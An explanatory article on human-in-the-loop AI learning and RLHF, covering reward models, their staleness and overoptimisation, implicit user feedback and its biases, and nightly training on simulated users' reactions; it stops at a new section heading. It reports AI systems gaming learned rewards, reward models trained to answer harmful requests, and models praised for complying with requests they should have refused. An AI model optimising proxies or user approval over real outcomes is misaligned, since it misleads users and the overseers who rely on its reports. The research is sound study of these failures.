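# Human-in-the-loop AI systems that learn from live feedback by evaluators and users

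## Human-in-the-loop learning and how it differs from classic RLHF

An AI system has a human in the loop when a person's judgment is a step in how the system acts or learns. Without that person, the system stalls or stops improving. Such systems are now common. For example, a programmer accepts or rejects a suggested line of code, a doctor corrects a drafted note, or a chatbot user clicks thumbs-down or rephrases a question. Some products discard these reactions, while others use them to change the next answer, a stored instruction, or the model's weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training.

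The best-known method of training on human judgment is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to raise a reward, a number learned from human comparisons of outputs. In classic RLHF, hired people compare outputs before release, and the model does not change afterward. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) class RLHF itself as human-in-the-loop learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer must specify the goal in advance as a reward, whereas in RLHF people define the goal through their judgments and can keep refining it. Systems that learn from live feedback are therefore related to classic RLHF and use most of its methods.

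### Deciding and teaching

A person in the loop can decide what happens to a particular output, as when a manager reads a drafted email and chooses whether to send it. They can also teach the system, so that their judgments change how it handles later cases.

Human feedback can decide what happens to an output, teach the system, or do both. If a manager rejects a drafted email but nobody records the rejection, the email isn't sent, but the system will draft the same bad email again. An annotator who ranks two answers to a question someone typed last month helps train the system, but too late to change the answer that person received. When a programmer rejects a suggested line of code, the line stays out of the file and the rejection can also go into a training set.

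When a person has to make a decision, the system must wait for them, but it can keep working while people teach it through feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues restrict their survey to methods in which the system continues without waiting for feedback and the person need not always be present, which they think is key to making the approach practical. However, a thumbs-down changes the system only after the bad answer has reached someone, so teaching can't replace approving or interrupting a system while it acts. Decisions can also be misleading as feedback. For example, if a manager in a hurry sends a mediocre draft, the log records an acceptance.

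### The loop, and the stages of a model's life

Suppose a company's AI assistant drafts a reply to a customer who wants a refund (the output). A support worker deletes a sentence that promises payment by Friday and sends the rest (the reaction). Software turns the edit into a form a computer can use, such as a pair of texts with the edited one marked as better, or a written rule against promising dates (the signal). Developers train the model's weights on the pair, or the system stores the rule (the change). The developers try the altered system on new cases (the test) and then give it to staff (the release), whose reactions to the new drafts start the cycle again.

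Any step can go wrong. The worker may have deleted the sentence because payments were slow that week, and a rule against dates would then remain after the delays ended. Some systems also skip steps, so a stored rule can affect the next email without being tested.

Researchers have run this cycle deliberately for some years. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an agent that had learned by imitating people. Volunteers or workers asked it to build towers out of various objects. The researchers collected 55,000 episodes, added human feedback, and used it to train a reward model, which predicts how people would judge an output or a piece of behaviour. They trained a new agent with the reward model, deployed that agent to collect more feedback, and repeated the process a second time. This was a proof of concept on a single task,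 and it left open how best to alternate between training and interaction.

People can give a system different kinds of input at different stages of its life. At the design stage, the system has no outputs to judge, so people can only describe what they want. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report facing this problem when they built InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of the language model GPT-3. Customers seldom sent instructions to the original GPT-3, so the team asked its annotators to invent some, partly from the uses people had listed when they joined the waiting list for OpenAI's service.

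Once a trainable model exists, hired people can show it good answers and compare its attempts, and internal testers and specialists can talk to it before launch. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the pre-launch stage for Meta's AI chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built seven versions between January and July 2024. Data vendors, user researchers and content specialists tried each version through an internal interface, and annotators chatted with the new and previous models at the same time, choosing between their replies at each turn. The team also ran small A/B tests (experiments that randomly assign users to different versions) on three of the seven.

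After launch, Nie and colleagues logged whether users continued a conversation within ten minutes, reacted with a heart or a thumb, or wrote a complaint. They still kept annotators' comparisons as the main source of reward, because the behavioural signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering.

A retired model receives no new feedback, but records of its past use can help train a successor. Most of InstructGPT's training prompts came from customers who had been using earlier versions of InstructGPT. Old outputs can also help restore skills that a newer version has lost. Meta's developers trained five successive RLHF versions of the chat model in *Llama 2* (2023), and for a while they drew each version's training samples only from the version before. The third version was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming lines. The developers then included the best samples from all earlier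 versions, which they report dealt with the problem, though they give no figures.

### Classic RLHF, step by step

InstructGPT is the usual example of classic RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through a screening test and trained the model in three steps.

In the first step, annotators wrote demonstrations of the answers they wanted to see, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. This is called supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model behaves roughly as intended, but writing good answers is slow, and imitation alone gives the model no information about which of two passable answers is better.

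In the second step, the team sampled several answers from its models for each of about 33,000 prompts and had an annotator rank four to nine of them. Ranking is efficient because one ordering of four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and one ordering of nine gives 36. The team used these pairs to train a reward model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r.

To get from "this person liked A better" to a number, the method needs an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952:

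P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that a person picks A is 50%. A gap of 1 in A's favour gives about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log sigmoid(r_winner − r_loser) averaged over the pairs. The loss is 0.31 for a pair in which the winner scores one point higher. If the winner scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31 and training adjusts the weights more.

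This formula depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so a reward of 4 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the annotators' own demonstrations averaged 0.

The third step is optimisation. The model answers about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The method is attractive because the reward model, which replaces the human annotators in this step, can score far more answers than any team of contractors could read.

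The quantity that training tries to raise has two parts:

average reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ supervised policy)

A policy is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output in a given situation. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from the one produced by the first step. It is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how many times as likely each answer has become. An answer that is now ten times as likely contributes about 2.3, and if nothing has changed, the divergence is 0. Training therefore rewards answers that score well but penalizes every departure from the model whose answers the annotators have seen, and the multiplier β sets the strength of that penalty.

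The divergence penalty restrains some models much more than others. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set its multiplier at 0.001. The divergence typically stayed under 100, so the penalty typically took less than 0.1 off the reward, and they suspected they could have done without it.

The results made the method standard. Annotators preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to those of the equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. Annotators who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that they had fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and themselves, and that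 an annotator reading a stranger's prompt may misjudge what the stranger wanted.

### The two side by side

| | Classic RLHF | Learning from live feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Paid annotators whom the developer selects and instructs | End users and experts at work, often with paid annotators alongside |
| When | Before release | During use, after release |
| In what form | Written demonstrations and side-by-side rankings | Ratings, edits, written replies, and behaviour such as accepting a suggestion |
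| Whose outputs | Mostly those of an earlier, supervised model | Those of the version now in use |
| Where the change lands | The weights | The weights, stored instructions, or only the next output |
| How fast | Once, at the end of a training project | Anywhere from the next reply to the next release |
| Who decides on release | The developer, after evaluating a finished model | The developer for new weights, often after an A/B test; for a stored correction, sometimes nobody |

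The Bradley–Terry model used in classic RLHF needs two answers to the same prompt, but a user who gives a thumbs-up has usually seen only one. Developers can create a pair by matching an edited text with the original, or by showing users two answers and asking which they prefer. They can also build a different kind of model, as Nie and colleagues did when they trained classifiers to predict whether a given reply would be followed by a thumbs-up or a further message from the user.

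Neither end users nor paid annotators are better judges in every respect. End users know the purpose of their requests, but nobody has screened or instructed them, and they want to complete a task, such as writing an email, rather than assess a model. Paid annotators' judgments are also noisy. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Bai and colleagues found that their own researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

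### Why a fixed reward model goes stale

In reinforcement learning, on-policy data are outputs from the current version of the model being trained, and off-policy data are outputs from other versions or other models. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that people use "on-policy" more loosely for human preference data. Strictly, the term requires outputs from the policy as it stands at each update, but in preference work it usually means outputs from the current family of models. This looseness is hard to avoid because annotators take days to finish a batch, while the weights change at every step.

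In the classic pipeline, the reward model learns from one policy's answers and then scores another's. For example, annotators might compare answers of 50 to 200 words and mostly prefer the longer one. The reward model would learn that longer answers are better, which is correct within that range. Optimisation could then push answers to 900 words, and the score would keep rising even though no annotator had judged answers of that length.

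Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse this as distribution shift, meaning that a model receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. They show that collecting more of the same comparisons does not solve the problem. With unlimited data, the reward model converges on its best approximation of how humans judge the old policy's answers. Unless it can represent human judgment perfectly, this is generally not its best approximation for the new policy's answers. The two typically coincide only at the first training step.

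Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the harm from optimising too far against a learned reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised against the smaller ones. The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. When they took the best-scoring of n samples, the gold score followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β is unrelated to the penalty above). The gain therefore peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had about the same effect as stopping early. It did not raise the gold score that a policy could reach at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues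 warned that this finding might depend on their settings.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) relate how far a policy can usefully move to the number of comparisons behind the reward model. With M comparisons and a permitted divergence of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, log M or K. They proved bounds of this form in a simplified model, then tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, where it accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. More annotation therefore brings sharply diminishing returns. Leaving aside a constant for how well comparisons carry over between prompts, doubling the useful distance requires squaring the number of comparisons, say from 10,000 to 100 million, and raises the gain by only about 41%.

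That proof assumes that whoever chose the pairs knew nothing about which answers were good. Fresh comparisons break this assumption because they come from a policy that has already learned from earlier ones, so annotators spend their time on answers close to the best the policy can currently produce. The formula therefore bounds what a single fixed round can achieve, but does not directly bound repeated rounds.

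A reward model can lose accuracy quickly in a live product. Nie and colleagues trained one on data up to 23 September 2024, and it picked the reply that annotators preferred in 72.5% of pairs from its own September batch. On the next three batches, from October to December, its accuracy was 57.2%, 55.8% and 57.5%, where guessing gives 50%. On comparisons from live back-and-forth chats, accuracy fell from 60.8% to between 50.0% and 51.3%, about the level of guessing. Each time the team added a new batch to the training data, accuracy on that batch recovered. Adding the December batch raised accuracy on December comparisons from 61.9% to 74.2%, and the resulting model did no worse on September's. These figures mix several causes, because the users' conversations could change along with the chat model over those months, but they suggest that a reward model in such a product stays accurate for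 about one batch.

Fresh prompts also helped. The same team trained two copies of one checkpoint (a saved version of a model's weights), one on prompts from the latest model's traffic and the other on prompts from older versions' traffic. In an A/B test, the first copy scored 10.6% higher than the second on the team's measure of engagement depth, roughly how much active users used the product, and 1.6% higher on its measure of engagement breadth. Meta was optimising for engagement, which is different from the quality of the replies.

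Collecting new comparisons on the current model's answers would solve this, as Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge, but it costs time and money, so they propose reweighting the old ones. A comparison counts for more if the current policy is more likely than the old one to produce both of its answers. For example, if each answer has become three times as likely, the comparison counts nine times as much. Periodically retraining the reward model with these weights improved the final policy on a summarisation task and a chatbot task. The derivation of the weights assumes that the mix of prompts, and people's preferences between any two given answers, stay the same. After release, users may start asking for other things or come to want different answers, and reweighting old comparisons will not reveal those changes.

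Developers can at least watch for the decay. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends tracking the distribution of scores, how often independent checks disagree, and which outputs earn an unusually high reward with little outside support. It also recommends judging a policy by tests that do not use the reward model that trained it.

### A difference of degree

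Classic RLHF and human-in-the-loop learning do not differ cleanly in whether learning continues after release. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the comparison and optimisation steps of RLHF "can be iterated continuously", with new comparisons on the current best policy used to train a new reward model and then a new policy. They did a little of this, though most of their comparisons came from the supervised models.

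Bai and colleagues at Anthropic went much further in the same year. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with an assistant, saw two candidate replies at each turn, and picked one to continue with. The team trained the best model it could, had crowdworkers compare its replies, mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies. It repeated this roughly weekly for about five weeks and gathered 22,000 comparisons. Each round produced a newly trained model instead of adjusting a running one.

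They did this to address the staleness problem. They had split their data in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, optimised a policy against one and scored it with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for optimisation gave higher scores than the other. They attributed this to having too little data on high-scoring answers. A policy trained to score well produces such answers, so deploying it helps collect them.

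To test whether fresh data itself helped, they trained two policies with the same settings, each on about 44,000 comparisons. The first used only comparisons of the original model's answers. The second used equal numbers of comparisons of answers from the original model, a version that picked the best of several samples, and the weekly models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is good evidence that each comparison is more useful for training when the answers come from better and more recent models. The experiment does not isolate the effect of weekly updating, since a third of the second dataset came from the best-of-several version. It also covers only helpfulness, as judged by the same kind of people who had supplied the training data.

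Meta followed a similar schedule for Llama 2. Annotators delivered over a million comparisons in weekly batches, and the team gathered new ones on the latest model before each new round of tuning, because the reward model's accuracy could otherwise drop quickly. According to Lambert, commercial annotation contracts also typically use weekly deliveries, for instance over six weeks. Ordinary users have started to provide comparisons too. ChatGPT has at times shown people two answers and asked which they prefer. Lambert notes that whether such choices are used for training or only for evaluation depends on the application.

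*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) describes three settings that can be placed on a scale by how often new human feedback updates the policy. In offline training, developers collect no more feedback once optimisation begins. In iterative training, they collect a large batch of comparisons between updates. In sequential training, they update the policy after every comparison. Classic RLHF sits at or near the offline end, and Anthropic's weekly training loop of 2022 sits in the middle. Some deployed systems are now closer to the sequential end because their developers update the weights several times a day. A system's position on the scale does not determine who gives the feedback. Anthropic used paid crowdworkers throughout, while a company could train once, offline, on a year of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its users.

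Learning directly from live feedback predates RLHF for language models. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) presented TAMER, a framework in which a person watches an agent act and signals approval or disapproval by pressing a button or saying "yes" or "no". At each time step, the program checks for a signal, uses any error in its prediction of that signal to correct its model of the trainer, and takes the action that the model predicts the trainer will like best. The trainer's approval is the only objective, with no separate reward, and each signal takes effect immediately, without a release step. *Deep TAMER* (2017) used a neural network to model the trainer, and people trained agents to play the Atari game Bowling in 15 minutes. Most of those agents then outplayed their trainers.

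Two details of the 2009 design matter for any system that learns from live feedback. Knox and Stone expected the trainer's standards to rise as the agent improved, so that the same behaviour would earn less praise. They had not tested this, but they chose a learning method that could adapt to changing feedback. They also had the agent ignore silence, which could mean that the trainer was content or had stopped watching.

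## Reading users' reactions

A system that learns from its users needs evidence of what they thought of its output. Explicit feedback is a judgment given on purpose, such as a thumbs-down or a written correction. Implicit feedback is behaviour from which a developer infers a judgment, such as accepting a suggestion, asking the same question again or closing the window. Explicit feedback is easier to interpret, but few people give it.

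### What a product can observe

In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), Nam, Salawa and Chandra studied nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used an AI assistant in their code editor. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Rating an answer interrupts their work and brings them no immediate benefit. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that frequent requests for ratings lower satisfaction, and explores mouse movements and gaze as substitutes for ratings.

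Users' behaviour supplies far more signals than their ratings do. In 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant, *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counted 10,337 repeated requests, 4,773 rephrased ones, 199 complaints, 756 "skims", in which the user's next message came too soon for them to have read the answer, and only 65 clicks on the dislike button. Behaviour is harder to interpret, however. A user may ask for a poem again because the first one was bad, or because they liked it and want another.

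Acceptance is a useful signal for code completion, where a programmer either accepts the suggested line or doesn't. Chat usually has no accept-or-reject step. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examines 395 proposals that assistants made in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who shared their logs in exchange for free access to OpenAI's GPT models. Users explicitly agreed to 7% of the proposals, went along with 41% without saying so, and neither acknowledged nor built on 24%.

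Silence is the most common reaction and the hardest to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a satisfied user may not copy the answer, so the lack of a positive signal doesn't mean the user was dissatisfied. Leaving is also ambiguous, because people leave both when they have what they need and when they have given up. Context sometimes helps distinguish the two. In a sample of 2,000 complaints, Hong and colleagues found that over 83% of conversations ended immediately after a poor reply to the complaint.

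| Signal | Frequency | Clarity | Delay | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Very low: 0.6% of turns in Google's editor | Clear direction, no reason | Seconds | Mostly people with strong reactions, especially unhappy ones |
| Accepting a suggestion | High where the product has an accept button | Moderate: people also accept output they plan to fix or haven't checked | Seconds | Favours output that looks right at a glance |
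| Editing a draft | Depends on the product | Clear about what changed, unclear about why | Minutes to days | Favours errors that are easy to spot and fix |
| Repeating or rephrasing a request | About 15,000 cases in 40,000 sessions | Moderate: the user may want another version | Next message | Misses people who give up |
| Follow-up message | Sentiment readable in about 8% of developers' turns | High if the user comments on the answer | Next message | Complaints outnumber praise |
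| Silence | Very high | Very low | None | Mixes satisfied, indifferent and absent users |
| Leaving or not returning | Everyone leaves a session eventually | Very low | Minutes to weeks | Also depends on habit, need and alternatives |

Slow signals are also hard to trace to a cause. Nam and colleagues compared the average sentiment of each developer's messages over four weeks with whether that developer used the assistant in the next four weeks, and found a correlation of only 0.15. Even a strong correlation would not have shown which answer led a developer to stop using the assistant.

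### Who gives ratings

Unhappy users often rate more than happy ones, which makes a product look worse than it is. Let q be the share of answers that are good, s₊ the chance that a user rates a good answer, and s₋ the chance that a user rates a bad one. If everyone who rates does so honestly, the share of ratings that are positive is:

q·s₊ / (q·s₊ + (1 − q)·s₋)

Suppose 80% of answers are good, and users rate 1% of the good ones and 6% of the bad ones. For every 1,000 answers, the developer receives 8 thumbs-up and 12 thumbs-down, so 40% of the ratings are positive even though 80% of the answers are good.

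More ratings won't fix this, because the developer observes only two rates but has three unknowns, which are the share of answers that are good, the share of good answers that users rate, and the share of bad answers that they rate. The same 8 and 12 ratings would also appear if only half the answers were good and users rated 1.6% of the good ones and 2.4% of the bad ones.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated such ratings on a public dataset, using GPT-4's scores as the truth. The raw average was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their statistical model estimates rating habits separately for each topic. It was off by 4 to 13 points when they gave it rough prior estimates of how often users give a thumbs-up and how far thumbs-down outnumber thumbs-up. Comparable models without those estimates were off by 22 to 33 points. The paper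 also cites an earlier filing on the same method, in which a live product's ratings implied 34% quality before correction and 83% after.

Biased ratings can still show which of two versions is better if users of both have the same rating habits. They are much less reliable for measuring how good either version is.

### How much feedback chat logs contain

Because ratings are rare, researchers have looked for users' judgments in their next messages. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) sampled 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of a million chats with 25 models. They removed offensive and non-English conversations, and 77 of the remaining 223 contained feedback. They found 101 instances: 37 repeated or rephrased requests, 24 requests for something missing from the answer, 18 corrections, 13 remarks that said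 the answer was wrong without correcting it, and 9 positive comments.

Studies report very different rates of feedback in users' messages. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to check 148,715 WildChat conversations for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision. About 12.8% contained at least one. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) classified 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and found that 82% expressed no judgment, 17% a negative one and 1% a positive one. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations and found feedback in more than half of the later messages. In its WildChat sample, 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth turn onward contained feedback.

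Part of the gap comes from counting conversations in one study and messages in the other, but the definition of feedback matters more. Liu and colleagues count a request to label the y-axis of a plot as negative feedback, because the first plot lacked the label. The same request could also be an ordinary next step. Peng and colleagues count relevant follow-up questions as positive because they see them as a sign of engagement. The same message could therefore push training in opposite directions, depending on which definition a developer uses.

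Across the studies, complaints outnumber praise. The ratio was about 15 to 1 in the feedback that Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted automatically. They suggest users complain more because correcting a model may get them a better answer, while thanking it doesn't.

Software has found this feedback with mixed success. The extraction model that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used flagged 134 passages in their hand-labelled conversations. Of these, 58 (43%) matched the human labels, and the model found 58% of the real cases. They considered many of its errors debatable and ran it on 334,319 conversations, which gave 173,859 examples. Using a newer prompt and GPT-4o-mini, Liu and colleagues flagged messages correctly 61% of the time but found only 36% of the feedback in full conversations. GPT-4 did better at the task that Shi and colleagues set. Its agreement with human annotators, measured by Cohen's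 kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, close to the agreement among the humans. Some errors are easy to prevent. Nam and colleagues noticed that their classifier mistook pasted error messages for anger, so they had it judge only the words the developer had written.

### Whether the feedback is good enough to learn from

Shi and colleagues turned their findings into 20,281 training pairs. In the main version, the worse answer in each pair was one that a user had complained about, and the better one was a new answer that GPT-4 wrote to suit the preference the user had expressed. Training Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, on these pairs raised its win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, adjusted for answer length, from 24.3% to 34.9%. Pairs that GPT-4 had written and ranked without user feedback raised it to 32.5%, so most of the gain came from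 imitating a stronger model, and the users' comments added a little.

Liu and colleagues had worse results when they trained the chat model Vicuna-7B to favour answers that users had praised and avoid those they had complained about. Its score on WildBench, a benchmark of difficult real requests, fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS data and to 24.3 with WildChat data. They then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the WildChat answers that users had complained about. Training Vicuna on rewrites that took the complaints into account raised its score on the easier MT-Bench from 6.09 to 6.86, but its WildBench score fell to 23.4. When GPT-4o-mini instead answered the original requests without seeing the complaints, Vicuna reached 28.0 on WildBench.

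Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When the researchers inspected them, they found users praising models for complying with requests the models should have refused.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that the fault lies partly in the evaluation. They planted errors in good answers, such as a deleted condition in a database command, and asked models to improve the answers with and without simulated feedback. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for a large model and from 43% to 78% for a small one. On real complaints, the large model's share rose from 70% to 89% and the small model's from 26% to 53%. But when only the version written with feedback had fixed a real problem, a strong AI judge preferred that version in 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the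 small model's.

The results on planted errors are better evidence than those on real complaints. The automatic check of whether a problem was solved agreed only weakly with human annotators on real complaints, with a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 on planted errors. The check also assessed whether the answer had addressed the complaint, which favours a model that has read the complaint. Still, the study gives a good reason to doubt negative results that rest on an AI judge alone.

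It also found that only 47.9% of the complaints would apply to everyone asking the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the correction is valid for that person, but a model that learned it as a general lesson would give vegan recipes to people who never asked for them.

Some complaints shouldn't count against a response, even for the user who made them. Peng and colleagues trained reward models on 186,000 labelled user reactions. In about 572 cases, fewer than 1 in 300, a user had complained about a justified refusal, and the researchers corrected the label. Without these corrections, the smaller reward model preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer 28.5% of the time, down from 90.4%. Its accuracy on harmless requests rose from 72.0% to 97.0%, because it favoured answering almost anything.

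With clean labels, the reward models matched or beat conventional ones on several benchmarks, but not all. For a fixed amount of data, reactions from ten times as many users produced a better model. This gives live products an advantage, since they can collect reactions from many more people than a small team of annotators.

### Training on reactions every night

These studies trained models once, on old logs. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested what happens when a model learns from reactions every night. The model was the 0.6-billion-parameter version of the open-weight Qwen3. It had to find and buy products matching written requests in WebShop, a simulated online store.

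Each day the model attempted 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge decided which attempts would become lessons. Overnight, training on those lessons adjusted a small set of added weights while the original weights stayed fixed. The model then took an exam of 50 tasks it never trained on, scored from 0 to 100. The experiments included 127 runs in total, lasting from 14 days to a year.

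Kongsilp compared five judges, with a model that never learned as a control:

| Judge | How it chose lessons | Mean score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | Kept attempts that earned at least half of the benchmark's reward | 63.2 |
| Stated verdict | Knew, without error, which kind of reaction the simulated user had chosen, and kept praised attempts | 41.6 |
| Self-judging | The learner assessed its own attempt without the user's reaction | 27.0 |
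| Self-judging with the user's words | The same, with the reaction included | 23.1 |
| Feedback sense, version 1 | A separate, fixed model read the request and reaction but never saw the attempt or result | 39.7, in a separate experiment |
| No learning | None | 14.2 |

Self-judging worked at first, with runs averaging 55 after a week, but they then lost most of the gain. In a year-long test of self-judging with the user's words, the average peaked at 52 around day 6, was back at its starting level of 15 by day 14, and ended the year at 5. A single run judged by the true outcome ended the year at 61. The comparison is not exact, because the model also got a second try at rejected tasks under every judge except the true outcome.

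The average for the stated verdict combines three runs that reached 54 to 61 with two that stayed at 14 to 19. This judge never accepted a failure, but it supplied at most seven lessons per run because the simulated user said "perfect" only after a fully correct purchase, which the untrained model rarely made.

### When politeness looks like success

Kongsilp tried to read reactions as a real product would have to, using a component called the feedback sense. This component, another 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, rated each reaction as exactly right, acceptable, partly wrong, wrong or unclear. The first two ratings produced a lesson, and an unclear reaction never did.

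Version 1 learned mainly from 39,775 of the labelled reactions that Peng and colleagues collected. With simulated users who reacted plainly to the outcome, four of its five runs reached 34 to 59. But it gave the highest score to the reaction of a user who thanked the assistant for trying and left to look elsewhere.

For version 2, a larger model labelled reactions from six public datasets and invented difficult cases, including sarcasm and polite disappointment. Kongsilp set the confidence threshold so that the sense would misread at most 3% of negative reactions as positive in held-out data. The simulated shoppers also became more realistic, and some now thanked the model after it failed. Two of the five runs reached 55 and 57, but the other three fell to between 0 and 3 on the first day and never recovered.

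On its first night, each of the three had learned from between one and three failures that the sense had scored as successes. In one case, the shopper wanted loafers and the model bought nothing. The shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me" and left, and the sense gave the attempt its top score.

Even a 3% error rate in reading reactions could be a problem on the first day, when successes are likely to be rare. The untrained model bought nothing on about 80% of exam tasks, and the simulated shopper gave up in half of those cases. If practice went the same way, 30 attempts would include about 12 give-ups and very few successes. If even one or two give-ups were misread as successes, they could make up most of the examples the model learns from that night.

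Version 3 therefore checked first whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and only then whether that verdict was good or bad. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, down from 15.8% for version 2. But it recognised only 59% of plain acceptances as approval, down from 70%. The test was not independent, because the instructions for labelling version 3's training data included an example almost identical to the loafers case.

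On day 14, four of the five version 3 runs scored 53 to 60. The fifth had learned from a single give-up on its first night and dropped to 0. The other four then fell to 36 to 44 by day 30 and 9 to 22 by day 60, about the level of self-judging, even though only 2% to 10% of the lessons were failures.

The cause is unknown. It may be a shortage of lessons, since version 3 accepted about two a day while the true-outcome judge accepted 20 or 21. However, version 1's runs had even fewer lessons and mostly kept their gains throughout their 14 days. Kongsilp proposes testing the explanation by limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day.

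Across 97 of the 14-day WebShop runs, the share of failed attempts among the lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the final score, where −1 would mean that more failures always went with a lower score. Excluding the runs judged by the true outcome, the correlation was −0.61. Part of this correlation is circular, because a model that has already collapsed can produce only failures to learn from.

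Comparing the runs on the first night is fairer because they all started at about the same level. Seven of the 20 runs that used a feedback sense learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and that run had never learned anything.

The model mostly learned a narrow skill, pressing the buy button. Before training, it completed a purchase on 19% of exam tasks. After 14 days of training on the true outcome, it did so on 99%, but the average quality of a purchase fell from 67 to 63. In the collapsed runs, the model had stopped pressing the button. One bad lesson may do less damage to a larger model or a more varied skill, but these experiments tested neither.

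### When the user cannot see the result

The WebShop user always knew what the model had bought, but Kongsilp's last experiment used τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which an assistant changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer can't see. Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the customer, and version 3 of the sense chose the lessons.

About 80% of the conversations accepted for training were failures in which the customer had thanked the assistant. For the 1.7-billion-parameter learner, only 47 of 232 accepted conversations had succeeded. In one of the others, a customer asked to cancel all their upcoming flights. The assistant did not complete the task, but the customer said that everything was perfect, so the failed conversation was used for training.

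When the larger learner learned from users' reactions, its overall exam score fell from 23% to 4% over 30 days. The score also fell when it learned from true outcomes, from 23% to 13%, apparently because about three quarters of the successful lessons came from airline tasks and the model got worse at phone support. With three runs per judge, the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance. The difference was much clearer on airline tasks, where runs that learned from true outcomes ended at 35% and runs that learned from reactions averaged 2%.

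In the loafers case, the shopper knew the purchase had failed, and the sense misread a polite goodbye. A more accurate sense, or one that abstains more often, can reduce such errors. The airline customer, by contrast, sincerely believed the flights had been cancelled. The sense read that belief correctly, and no improvement in reading can recover information the customer never had.

Real users often can't tell whether an assistant's work is correct. Nam and colleagues note that a developer may be pleased with code that is subtly wrong, or annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand. A product that learns from such reactions also needs other evidence, such as a database check or a code test. Kongsilp suggests watching for later consequences, such as a returned item or a cancelled booking, but has not tested this. Every user in these experiments was simulated, so the 80% figure does not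 show how often real customers thank an assistant for work it failed to do.

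## Feedback from experts during live work

The airline customer in Kongsilp's experiment could not see whether the assistant had cancelled the flights, but a human support agent with access to the bookings could have checked. Experts often know things that end users don't, and they have a reason to judge a draft carefully before sending it under their own name. Developers can record those judgments as the work happens, instead of paying people to label old cases separately.

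### Judging replies while helping customers

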